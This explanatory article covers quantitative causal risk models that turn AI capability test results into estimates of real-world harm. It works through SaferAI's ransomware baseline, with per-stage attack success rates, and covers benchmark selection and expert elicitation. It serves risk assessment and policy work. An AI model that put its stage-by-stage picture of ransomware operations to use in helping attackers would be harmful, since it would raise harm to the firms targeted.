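# Quantitative causal risk models linking AI capabilities to real-world harm

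## What does a causal risk model add to a test of what an AI can do?

A quantitative causal risk model describes in numbers how an AI system's abilities could lead to real-world harm. Its builders choose one route to harm, such as a criminal gang using a chatbot to break into a hospital's network. They split the route into steps, assign each a probability or quantity, and combine the figures into an estimate of yearly deaths or financial losses. Engineers have estimated the dangers of nuclear reactors this way since the 1970s, and researchers began doing the same for AI around 2024, mostly for cybercrime and biological attacks. In this field, an "AI model" is the system under study, usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, and a "risk model" is the calculation about its effects.

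Most judgements about dangerous AI rest on a test of what the system can do, which is simpler than a causal risk model. The tester gives an AI model a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and counts how many it completes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, then unreleased, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark where the tasks are to write working attacks on known software flaws. Because the answers might have leaked into Astra's training data, OpenAI built a fresh version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. The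 company did not estimate how many more attacks would succeed because of Astra, or what they would cost.

### If this capability, then these safeguards

OpenAI was applying a rule it had written beforehand. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the general form of such rules. If an AI model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must hold back release or further development until it does. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy models above its thresholds until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks of severe harm. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first framework of this type in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other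 companies that have since adopted similar ones.

Someone who expects AI to help build weapons next year and someone who doubts it ever will can both accept the rule, because it requires the safeguards only if the capability appears. The developer also doesn't need to estimate how many criminals there are or predict what they will do.

The drawback is that the rule treats danger as yes or no. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the leading developers' cyber thresholds and found mostly strict cut-offs, many of them worded with undefined qualifiers such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few contain numbers. One of the AI company Magic's thresholds is a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure, and xAI defines a catastrophic event as one with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion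 in damage. Google DeepMind's wording, "additional expected harm at severe scale", comes closest to the language of risk, but it doesn't include a figure for the harm.

Developers have begun to revise the pattern. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when safeguards were not ready, and promised regular Risk Reports that assess both the overall risk and the part its own models add. According to Williams and Freund, one of its reasons was that burdensome obligations at each threshold had given the company a motive not to declare that a model had crossed one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also needs a broader approach than its current framework, but the additions it describes are monitoring, alignment and security measures, not estimates of harm.

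### Hazard, harm and risk

A capability test measures a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. Harm is the resulting damage, which the risk models count in deaths or money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes AI capabilities as hazards because they are dual-use. For example, a thief and a software owner can use the same skill to find a flaw. A risk scenario is one specified route from hazard to harm, with a given actor, target and method. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot be its output, because it leaves out who attacks, whom they attack, and what else has to go right for the attack to succeed.

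CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares two biology experiments that illustrate the gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out. In one, non-experts who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on how many completed a multi-stage procedure. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, well behind today's, and a statistically insignificant result does not prove that the effect was zero. Still, the findings are compatible, because better protocols do little for an attacker who can't do the laboratory work.

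As the Carnegie Endowment explains, most capability tests are deliberately easier than the feared task, so that a poor score can show that an AI model is far from dangerous. A good score proves much less. Once AI models reach 100%, the test can no longer rule out danger, and its designers never meant it to measure how much harm would follow.

Risk, in the usual engineering sense, has more parts than a score can hold. Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick defined it in 1981 through three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? For harm that comes from repeated attempts, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn the definition into a product:

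risk = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

If attempts are counted per year and harm is measured in dollars, the result is in dollars per year. Each quantity on the right is a risk factor, and analysts can split it further. The product combines likelihood and severity into one number, whereas the answers to Kaplan and Garrick's three questions keep them separate. A certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $1 million, though few governments would treat them alike.

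Baseline risk is the value of the product when attackers have no useful help from AI. Uplift is the change that access to AI causes, in one factor or in the total. Because the factors multiply, moderate gains compound. If AI makes attempts 1.5 times as frequent, 1.5 times as likely to succeed and 1.5 times as damaging, harm more than triples. Jackson and colleagues point out that most developers' frameworks instead use the AI already on the market as the baseline for a new model. Each release can then appear to add little risk, even if the total increase over a world without AI is large.

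### A worked example

Suppose criminal gangs make 1,000 attempts a year to break into company networks. All numbers in this example are invented. Three yes-or-no variables matter: whether the gang has useful AI help, whether the target has patched its software (installed the latest security fixes), and whether the break-in succeeds. Half the attempts come from gangs with AI help. A fifth of the targets are unpatched, and the gangs cannot tell in advance which ones.

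| Gang | Target | Attempts | Break-ins | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI help | Unpatched | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| AI help | Patched | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| No AI help | Unpatched | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| No AI help | Patched | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |
| All | All | 1,000 | 170 | 17% |

The first four percentages are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event given that certain conditions hold. For example, the top row is P(break-in | AI help, unpatched) = 0.60.

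A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a probability distribution for each variable given the variables that point to it. Here, arrows run from AI help and from patching to the break-in. No arrows point to AI help or patching, so each needs only one probability (50% with AI help, 20% unpatched). The break-in needs four probabilities, one for each combination of AI help and patching. These six numbers determine every other probability in the example.

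We can calculate the risk by following the arrows. With AI help, 120 of 500 attempts succeed (24%); without it, 50 of 500 do (10%). Overall, 17% succeed, so if a break-in costs its victim $200,000, yearly harm is 1,000 × 0.17 × $200,000 = $34 million. If no gang had AI help, it would be 1,000 × 0.10 × $200,000 = $20 million. That is the baseline risk, and the other $14 million is the uplift. The same AI makes success six times as likely against patched targets but only one and a half times as likely against unpatched ones, so the uplift depends on the state of the defences as well as on the AI.

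Analysts use test results as evidence when they set a risk model's inputs. Suppose a new AI model gets a very high score on a hacking benchmark, and analysts therefore raise the share of attempts with useful AI help from 50% to 80%. The chance of a break-in becomes 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 21.2%, and yearly harm rises by about a quarter, to $42.4 million. Analysts could not have worked out the size of that increase from the score alone.

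Evidence also works against the direction of the arrows. Return to the original 50%, and suppose an investigator knows only that one particular break-in succeeded. Of the 170 successes, 120 involved AI help, so the probability that this gang had it rises from 50% to 71%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(AI help | break-in) = P(break-in | AI help) × P(AI help) ÷ P(break-in) = 0.24 × 0.50 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 0.71

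The news also raises the probability that the target was unpatched, from 20% to 59% (100 of the 170). If the investigator then confirms that the target was unpatched, the probability of AI help drops back to 60%, because the missing patch partly explains the break-in. If the target turns out to be patched, the probability of AI help rises to 86%. AI help and patching were unrelated before the attack, but they are related once the outcome is known.

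The arrows stand for causes, which matters when somebody intervenes. A criminal break-in is evidence of AI help, but one that the company's own security staff stage as an exercise is not, because it has a different cause. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalised Bayesian networks, also worked out the mathematics for predicting the effects of interventions. In this example, if every company patched its software and AI stayed as capable as before, the expected number of break-ins would fall to 87.5 a year and the harm to $17.5 million, which is below the baseline.

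Larger networks are harder to fill in because each yes-or-no cause added to an event doubles the number of conditional probabilities that event needs. An event with ten causes needs 1,024, and there are few records of AI-assisted attacks to take them from. Model builders therefore simplify, often by treating each step as either a success or a failure, which leaves out partial successes.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

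The $34 million estimate depends on figures that nobody would know exactly in a real case. Monte Carlo simulation replaces each figure with a range. Suppose the analysts are 90% sure that the gangs make between 500 and 2,000 attempts a year, that between 8.5% and 34% succeed, and that the average break-in costs between $40,000 and $1 million. A computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the three, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results form a 90% credible interval, which contains the true value with 90% probability if the inputs are sound.

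If each range follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval in the example runs from about $5 million to about $220 million a year. Multiplying the three low ends gives $1.7 million, and multiplying the three high ends gives $680 million. The simulated interval is narrower because all three factors rarely land at the same extreme. The median is still $34 million, but a few very bad draws raise the mean to about $66 million. A risk model's headline figure can therefore nearly double depending on whether it is the median or the mean.

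This calculation draws the three values independently, but they may move together. AI that makes break-ins easier probably also leads more people to try. High numbers of attempts would then coincide with high success rates, which would raise both the mean and the upper end of the interval. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their own method leaves out this link between the number of attackers and their chance of success. Their simulations also represent uncertainty about the average level of each factor, not its variation from year to year, so the harm in a given year could fall outside the interval even if the interval is sound.

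Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation can be used together. A network specifies how the factors depend on one another, and a simulation carries the uncertainty about them through to the total. Murray and colleagues combine the two, taking ranges from expert judgement where records are missing. Jackson and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast when they present Bayesian networks as an alternative to Monte Carlo simulation, which in their view typically requires established historical data.

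### From 2024 to autumn 2026

In 2024, while developers were writing their first if-then frameworks, some researchers recommended expected harm as the measure for misuse thresholds. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) then urged developers to map, step by step, how an AI model's capabilities could lead to real harm. The first numerical attempts came the same year. Murray and colleagues converted scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, into risk estimates, and Luca Righetti estimated how much AI help might raise the probability of a lone attacker starting an epidemic. In December 2025 the organisation SaferAI published Murray and colleagues' general method with a companion set of cybercrime models, the most detailed application so far. A month later Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed Bayesian networks for setting cyber thresholds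 and used phishing as their case study. In July, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applied SaferAI's method to cyber and biological misuse, and found the biological evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to compare the SaferAI and Berkeley approaches, and reported that the field had no consensus on what counts as the state of the art.

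## How is a harm scenario broken into steps that can be given numbers?

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine risk scenarios. It gives the full baseline for one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in enough detail for a reader to redo the arithmetic by hand. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this scenario the criminals also steal data and threaten to publish it, which security firms call double extortion. In the baseline, where AI gives them no useful help, the criminals cause about $102 million of harm a year.

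### Choosing the scenarios

Murray and colleagues describe each scenario by its actor, target and method. They grade actors on the operational capacity (OC) scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (the most capable states, on their highest-priority operations). RAND's scale grades operations, so an "OC3 actor" here is a group whose operations reach OC3 at most. The targets come from American and British government lists of critical sectors, and the methods come from a study of real incidents in which attackers tried to use AI. The team reworked the list of methods with cybersecurity experts because some entries, such as phishing, are only one stage of an attack.

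In their general method, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of actor, target and method. They kept those that have been common in the past. They dropped unrealistic ones (amateurs rarely manage to attack critical infrastructure), near-duplicates, and any where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Nine scenarios remained:

| Actor | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Financially attractive or data-rich organisations | Phishing and fraudulent business emails |
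| OC2 | Financially attractive or data-rich organisations | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords |
| OC2 | Financially attractive or data-rich organisations | Theft of login details for resale |
| OC3 | Financially attractive or data-rich organisations | Flooding a service with traffic |
| OC3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
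| OC4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Government, defence and communications | Espionage |

The two ransomware scenarios differ only in the size of the target, and so do the two sabotage scenarios. Comparing the scenarios within each pair can show whether AI lets attackers take on larger targets.

The nine scenarios are not a fair sample for estimating how often AI helps attackers, because the team left out cases where it expected little uplift. The team also preferred common attacks, which excluded new kinds, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues defended this preference in December 2025, arguing that new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, a period that is now ending. The nine scenarios also don't add up to total cyber risk, because the team often narrowed a scenario to make it easier to estimate.

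It can also be hard to decide where a scenario ends. A criminal who steals login details and sells them has finished before most of the harm occurs, because the buyer carries out the damaging attack. The team modelled the thief's work in detail, estimated the buyer's attack only roughly, and suggested linking separate models in future.

### Four factors

Each model has the same four parts:

yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

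The first two factors together make up the frequency of attempts. Murray and colleagues separate them because AI could draw new gangs into crime or let existing gangs attack more often, and an expert may have different views on each.

The number of attempts and the success rate must use the same definition of an attempt. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. If about 3,000 criminals do this work, each would have to make some 160,000 attempts a year, so that figure probably includes every phishing email or automated scan. In the ransomware model, an attempt begins only when a gang has found a vulnerable system and tries to break in. Either definition can give the right total, but multiplying the number of scans by the success rate of serious break-ins would enormously overstate the harm.

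Splitting the four factors much further would make each question easier to answer, and a model with many steps can show where attackers fail most often. But any list of steps misses some routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole. Two experts may also picture different methods for the same step, so their combined answers may not describe an attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert can estimate each step. They also keep a stage whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

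### Which stages count

The SaferAI team divides the probability of success using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its main entries are tactics, which MITRE defines as the attacker's goals, or "the reason for performing an action". Each tactic has a list of techniques for reaching that goal. The version the team used had 14 tactics. There are now 15, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), because MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April.

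A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. The ransomware model leaves out three tactics. Persistence, which means keeping a long-term foothold, appeared in 82% of the ransomware attacks that the response firm Coveware observed during part of 2022, but a gang that works quickly can manage without it. Credential Access is left out because it overlaps with Privilege Escalation. Defense Evasion matters throughout an attack, so the team includes it in the other stages to avoid counting it twice.

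That leaves 11 stages. For each, the table gives the most likely success rate, the 5th to 95th percentile range, and the main support Murray and colleagues offer.

| Stage | Attacker's aim | Success rate (range) | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find targets | 100% | Firms can't stop outsiders from scanning their public systems |
| Resource Development | Obtain tools | 100% | Happens beyond the firm's reach |
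| Initial Access | Get into the network | 60% (25–90%) | Attackers choose flaws that they can exploit reliably; the team found no success rates |
| Execution | Run malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | About half of companies, of unstated size, had advanced detection tools |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | 70% (25–90%) | 34% of medium-sized companies use multi-factor login, against 87% of large ones |
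| Discovery | Map the network | 85% (70–95%) | Small firms often have undivided networks and few staff to follow up alerts |
| Lateral Movement | Reach other machines | 65% (50–80%) | 34% of companies in a UK survey keep a backup isolated from the internet |
| Collection | Gather data to steal | 90% (75–95%) | 17% of small businesses encrypt their data |
| Command and Control | Stay in contact with hacked machines | 90% (80–100%) | Few small firms restrict outgoing traffic |
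| Exfiltration | Move the data out | 85% (70–90%) | Few small firms have tools that detect data leaving |
| Impact | Encrypt the files | 80% (60–90%) | 58% of backups fail during recovery |

None of these percentages comes from a record of attempts and outcomes. Gangs publicise their successes, victims often keep quiet, and nobody can count unnoticed attacks. The supporting statistics mostly describe how common a defence is, not how often it works. The wide ranges for Initial Access, Execution and Privilege Escalation reflect these gaps in the data. Those three stages matter most because, at the most likely values, 79% of attempts fail at one of them.

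One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test this safeguard, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and deliberate falsehoods may be easier to spot than honest errors.

AI can't raise the success rate of a step already set at 100%, such as reconnaissance, even though better reconnaissance could help a gang choose easier victims. An expert who expects this benefit has to record it as a higher success rate at a later stage, and may forget to do so.

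### Combining techniques

For some stages, the team separately estimates the chance that each technique within the stage succeeds. For example, two techniques might succeed 40% and 50% of the time (invented figures) and be independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probability that the other succeeds.

- **AND:** the attacker needs both. The stage succeeds 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time.
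- **OR:** either is enough, and the attacker can try both. The stage succeeds 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time.
- **CHOICE:** either is enough, but the attacker can try only one. The stage succeeds between 40% and 50% of the time, depending on how often attackers choose each.

Both figures assume that the techniques succeed or fail independently. If the same defence stops both techniques, trying the second after the first has failed adds little, and the OR figure falls towards 50%. If the same weakness lets both succeed, the AND figure rises towards 40%.

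These rules barely affect the ransomware baseline, because Murray and colleagues estimate almost every stage as a single step. They split only the Impact stage, into encrypting the files (80%) and getting the victim to pay (30%). They then move the payment into the damage factor, since an attack is costly even if the victim refuses to pay.

### The product rule

The probability that every step succeeds is a product of conditional probabilities:

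P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ means that the first step succeeds, and so on. The rule holds for any set of events in any order. Leaving out the two stages at 100%, the ransomware baseline gives:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

An attempt therefore succeeds about 6.4% of the time. This is correct only if each figure is the chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Murray and colleagues claim that an expert need only assume that the previous step succeeded. They argue that this gives the same answer because an attack fails if any step fails.

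The reason is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose an attack has nine necessary steps. Half of all firms have weak defences, and each step would work against 90% of those firms and 10% of the others. Among firms of the same type, the steps are independent. The true probability that all nine work is about 19%, and almost all the successes are against weak firms.

A shortcut is to condition each step only on the one before. A single success suggests that the firm is weak, so the next step has an 82% chance of success. Eight successes in a row would make it almost certain that the firm is weak, but the shortcut uses only the most recent one and keeps every later step at 82%. The product is 0.5 × 0.82⁸, or about 10%, roughly half the true figure. Ignoring the dependence between steps and multiplying nine average success rates of 50% would give 0.2%.

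The shortcut is exact if a gang must complete the steps in order, because success at one step then implies success at all the earlier ones. It is also exact if the earlier history adds no information once we know that the previous step succeeded. Murray and colleagues can't assume the first condition, because they say that their order of steps need not match that of a real attack and that an attacker may use one tactic several times. The second condition is unlikely to hold because firms' defences differ so much.

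The baseline is sounder than the claim. In estimating Lateral Movement, the team assumes that the gang has already gained higher permissions, two stages earlier in the list. For Impact, it reasons that a gang that has got this far must already have considerable control. Both judgements take the whole history into account, as the product rule requires. The danger is greater when the team asks other people to estimate the effect of AI and mentions only the previous step. Murray and colleagues point out that conditioning on an AI model's benchmark score also captures some of the links between steps. But the score measures the attacker's AI, and the links in the nine-step example come from the firms' defences.

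### From 6.4% to $102 million

Murray and colleagues estimate the number of groups by multiplying a starting count by a series of percentages. Many ransomware gangs are affiliates, which use a larger criminal organisation's software in return for a share of the ransom. The paper assumes there are 700 affiliates worldwide, about 200 of which are OC3 groups of around ten people. It estimates that 40% of these groups attack firms of the right size (roughly 75 to 250 employees), that 40% of those practise double extortion, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten groups, with a range of 1 to 40.

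The double extortion share is especially uncertain. In other sources the team cites, 83% to 96% of ransomware cases involved data theft, although some of those attacks may not have involved encryption. A share of 90% would give about 21 groups.

The team made three rough estimates of how many attacks a group attempts each year. Ten people could probably manage three a week, or about 150 a year. The team also estimated 350 from past successes, and 400 by guessing that a group needs one paid ransom a month to keep its members motivated. It settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, giving the most weight to the first estimate.

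The figure of 350 depends on counting affiliates inconsistently. Affiliates of LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, averaged about three victims a year each, and those of another operation about six. The team applies a rate of three or four successes a year to each person, so a group of ten has 30 to 40. But when it counts groups, it treats each affiliate as a whole group, which would have only three to six successes a year. The baseline's 200 attempts at a 6.4% success rate give about 13 successes, which is between these two ranges.

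Damage consists of ransom payments and recovery costs. The team estimates that 30% of victims pay a ransom, at an average of $550,000, which makes $165,000 per successful attack (range $50,000 to $400,000). Recovery, including lost business, costs another $650,000 (range $300,000 to $1.5 million). The recovery estimate comes from a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos, which asked firms about their most serious attack and so may overstate the usual cost. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the average recovery cost across firms of all sizes is $1.7 million, up 11% in a year.

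The two parts add up to $815,000, which the team rounds to $0.8 million. The total is then:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This corresponds to 2,000 attempts and 128 successes. The calculation uses the most likely value of each factor, without simulation. The mean is probably higher, because the ranges for groups, attempts and damage extend further above the most likely value than below it. The total is about $29,000 a year with every factor at the low end of its range and about $16 billion with every factor at the high end. As in the earlier break-in example, a simulated 90% interval would be much narrower.

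The baseline may also include some effect of AI. Murray and colleagues argue that most of their data predate criminals' widespread use of AI, but the recovery cost and several other inputs date from 2025, when they say AI was already giving some attackers meaningful help.

### Does the baseline match reported ransoms?

As a check, Murray and colleagues compare the ransom part of their estimate with known payments. The ten groups together would collect about $20 million a year. Their roughly 100 members are among some 3,000 people working as affiliates. If all 3,000 collected ransoms at the same rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, had reported $813 million for 2024. It later raised that figure to $892 million and put 2025 at about $820 million so far, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025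 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

The team also estimates that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year, or perhaps $150,000 after costs. That is well above the $30,000 salary it assumes for a Russian cybersecurity professional, but low compared with the $1.9 million that one LockBit affiliate extorted over about three years.

The match with worldwide ransoms is only a partial check, because it tests the income per criminal and not the number of groups, which has the widest range of the four factors. With 20 groups instead of ten, the ransoms and the number of members would both double, so the worldwide figure would still be $600 million. The comparison also leaves out recovery costs, which are four-fifths of the damage.

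Other figures in the same paper allow a rough check on the number of successful attacks. Ransomware gangs were claiming about 600 to 800 victims a month. Applying the paper's shares for firm size, double extortion and entry through a software flaw leaves 330 to 450 victims a year. Groups of ten make up 29% of affiliates but include two-thirds of the people, so they might account for 100 to 300 of these attacks. The baseline's 128 is within that range, though an error in the shares would affect both figures.

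Estimates of the share of victims who pay vary. Chainalysis's rate fell from 63% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* gives 20% for the last quarter of 2025, while Sophos (2026) found that 48% of victims with encrypted files paid. The rates probably differ because the sources count different sets of victims. Raising the payment rate from 20% to 48% would raise the worldwide ransom figure in the team's check from about $420 million to $1 billion. Total harm in the scenario would vary much less, from $97 million to $117 million, because recovery costs are much larger than ransoms.

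### Partial success

In the model, each stage either succeeds or fails, and a failure at any stage means no harm occurs. Real attacks, however, can partly succeed. If a gang encrypts a firm's files but fails to steal its data, the gang has less leverage, but the firm still has to recover its systems.

If the encryption stage works equally well whether or not the theft does, about 39 attacks a year encrypt the files without completing the theft, and another 32 steal the data but fail to encrypt anything. The model treats these 71 attacks as harmless and counts only 128 as harmful. If the 39 attacks with encryption cost the usual $650,000 each to recover from, they would add about $25 million a year. Some of this may already be in the damage figure, because the survey behind it probably included partly successful attacks.

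A partial failure can also affect what happens next. A gang may get into a network but leave traces that make it more likely to be discovered later. In the model, all break-ins count as equal, so the expert has to average over clean and clumsy ones when estimating the later stages. Repeated stages cause a similar difficulty. A gang may need to move between machines many times, and the expert must turn all those moves into one probability, even though a method that has worked once is likely to work again.

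### One route per scenario

The ransomware model also covers only attacks that enter through a software flaw in an internet-facing system. In the data behind the baseline, such flaws caused 29% of attacks on firms of this size, and stolen login details caused 30%. These shares change from year to year. Sophos reports that the leading causes were different in 2026, with malicious email at 26%.

Leaving out the other routes understates the risk if a gang that fails at one route tries another, but not if separate models cover those routes and each gang sticks to one method. Suppose a second way in would work 40% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the first. The chance of getting in then rises from 60% to 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76%. This raises overall success from 6.4% to 8.1%, and yearly harm from $102 million to about $130 million.

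Steps that both routes share should be calculated only once, as Murray and colleagues specify. Both routes lead into the same network, where the gang faces the same later stages, so their outcomes aren't independent. Using the OR rule to combine the success rates of the complete routes, 6.4% and 4.3%, would give 10.4%, which is too high. Bayesian networks often also include a "leak" term, a small probability that the event happens by a route nobody modelled. The team acknowledges its importance but sets it to zero for simplicity.

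Modelling a single route can also make a defence look better than it is. In the ransomware model, a measure that halves the chance of getting in through a software flaw halves the estimated harm, to $51 million a year. If some gangs switched to stolen passwords, the true reduction would be smaller.

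## How do test results and expert judgement become probabilities?

The ransomware baseline describes gangs without useful AI help. To estimate uplift, analysts need a second value for each risk factor, such as the chance that a gang with a particular AI model gets into a network. No records give that number, so SaferAI shows cybersecurity experts tasks from a benchmark and asks how much an AI that could solve them would help an attacker.

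### Choosing the benchmarks

A key risk indicator is a measurement used as evidence about a risk factor. In their general method, Murray and colleagues consider four kinds: benchmarks, red-teaming (experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of an AI model), uplift studies (people attempt a task with and without AI) and reports of real incidents. They regard red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive, but both are expensive and apply to one model at a time, so the results soon go out of date. Incident reports involving AI are still too scarce. The team chose benchmarks because anyone can rerun them cheaply on each new model.

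The team set several conditions for the benchmark. The best AI models had to score well below the maximum, which left room to measure further progress. Other researchers had to accept the benchmark as a sound test. Its tasks had to resemble the steps of a real attack, and the team had to be able to rank them by difficulty. The grading also had to stay fixed, because when another AI does the grading, updating it can change what a score means.

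Murray and colleagues examined 24 benchmarks for the cybercrime models. Most were unsuitable, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or used a language model as the grader. The team kept two, Cybench and BountyBench.

Cybench contains 40 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the player has to break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. *BountyBench* (2025) uses real flaws from 25 open-source systems whose owners had paid rewards to the people who reported the flaws. Its tasks are to detect a new flaw, exploit a specific flaw, or patch a specific flaw.

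Scores on the three types differ widely. When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, it used a detection score of 12.5% as the best BountyBench result. In the original tests, Stanford AI Lab reported scores of 40% to 67.5% for exploiting flaws. A gang that attacks through publicly known flaws needs to exploit them more than detect them, so SaferAI's choice may understate how much AI could help such a gang in 2025.

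Each risk factor depends on only one of the two benchmarks. If a factor depended on both, the experts would have to judge 25 combinations for it, because each benchmark has five levels of ability. The team generally used Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting real systems. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people), although the phishing scenario relies on it.

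### From a score to a question

SaferAI describes an imagined AI by the hardest task it can solve, because a bare score such as 55% would mean little to an expert on ransomware. This requires ranking the tasks by difficulty. Cybench ranks its challenges by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. This is a rough guide, since a challenge can take a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult.

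BountyBench has no reliable equivalent, so the team had a language model rank its tasks in four ways. It gave each task a difficulty score, estimated how long a human would need, repeatedly picked the easiest remaining task, and repeatedly picked the hardest. The team merged the four lists with a Borda count, which adds up each task's positions in the lists and orders the tasks by their totals. If position 1 is the easiest, a task in positions 10, 12, 9 and 15 totals 46 and ranks as easier than one that totals 68. A cybersecurity expert independently ranked some of the tasks as a check.

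The team then chose five tasks from each benchmark, spread across the range of difficulty. For each risk factor and each task, the experts estimate how likely attackers are to succeed at the relevant step if they have full access to an AI and this task is the hardest it can solve. This means the AI succeeds more than nine times in ten at this task and at easier ones, and usually fails at harder ones. The experts should also consider what else such an AI could probably do. Researchers put similar conditional questions to biologists in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

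In the Bayesian network, the hardest task an AI model has solved is a variable that the risk factors depend on. Once an analyst sets the variable's level, each factor takes the distribution that the experts gave for that level. For a real AI model, the analyst must first work out which level fits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had completed 55% of Cybench, which the team matched to a challenge called Labyrinth Linguist. The match is approximate because an AI model that scores 55% may have failed some easy tasks and solved some hard ones.

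### The pilot study

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a first trial of the method on a single step. In the scenario, a crime group sends tailored phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500 share index, installs malware on its systems and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the chance that the group successfully develops and deploys the malware. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI.

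The two-hour online workshop used five Cybench challenges, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each challenge, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in their group, and two and a half minutes to revise it. They put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40–65% with an AI that could solve all of Cybench.

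These figures come from very few people. The organisers invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of the 11 couldn't attend, two left after the first hour, and Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two more who had misunderstood the question. By the fourth challenge, five people's answers remained. The three in one group gave final estimates of 60%, 55% and 60%, while the two in the other both gave 33%.

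The groups gave similar averages for the easiest challenge, 28% and 27%. Their estimates diverged because they disagreed about what the harder challenges showed. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI that can solve difficult problems would supply the skill they lack. The other group pointed out that competition challenges are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use an AI effectively. This disagreement explains much of the width of the 40–65% range.

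Individual answers were also unstable. One expert's estimate for the easiest challenge fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion. In the more worried group, two of the three remaining members gave lower final estimates for the third challenge than for the second. By assumption, an AI that can solve the third can also solve the second, so it should help at least as much. Their written reasons suggest that they were judging how useful the challenge itself was, rather than the AI's overall ability. One of them found the challenge merely tedious.

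Participants always saw the challenges in order from easiest to hardest, which may have pushed estimates up, as some said they felt inclined to raise their figure each time. Participants also asked whether the AI could solve a challenge every time or only once. SaferAI later settled this by defining success as solving a task nine times in ten. Murray and colleagues concluded that more competition puzzles would not help, and recommended tests closer to real attacks.

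### The IDEA protocol

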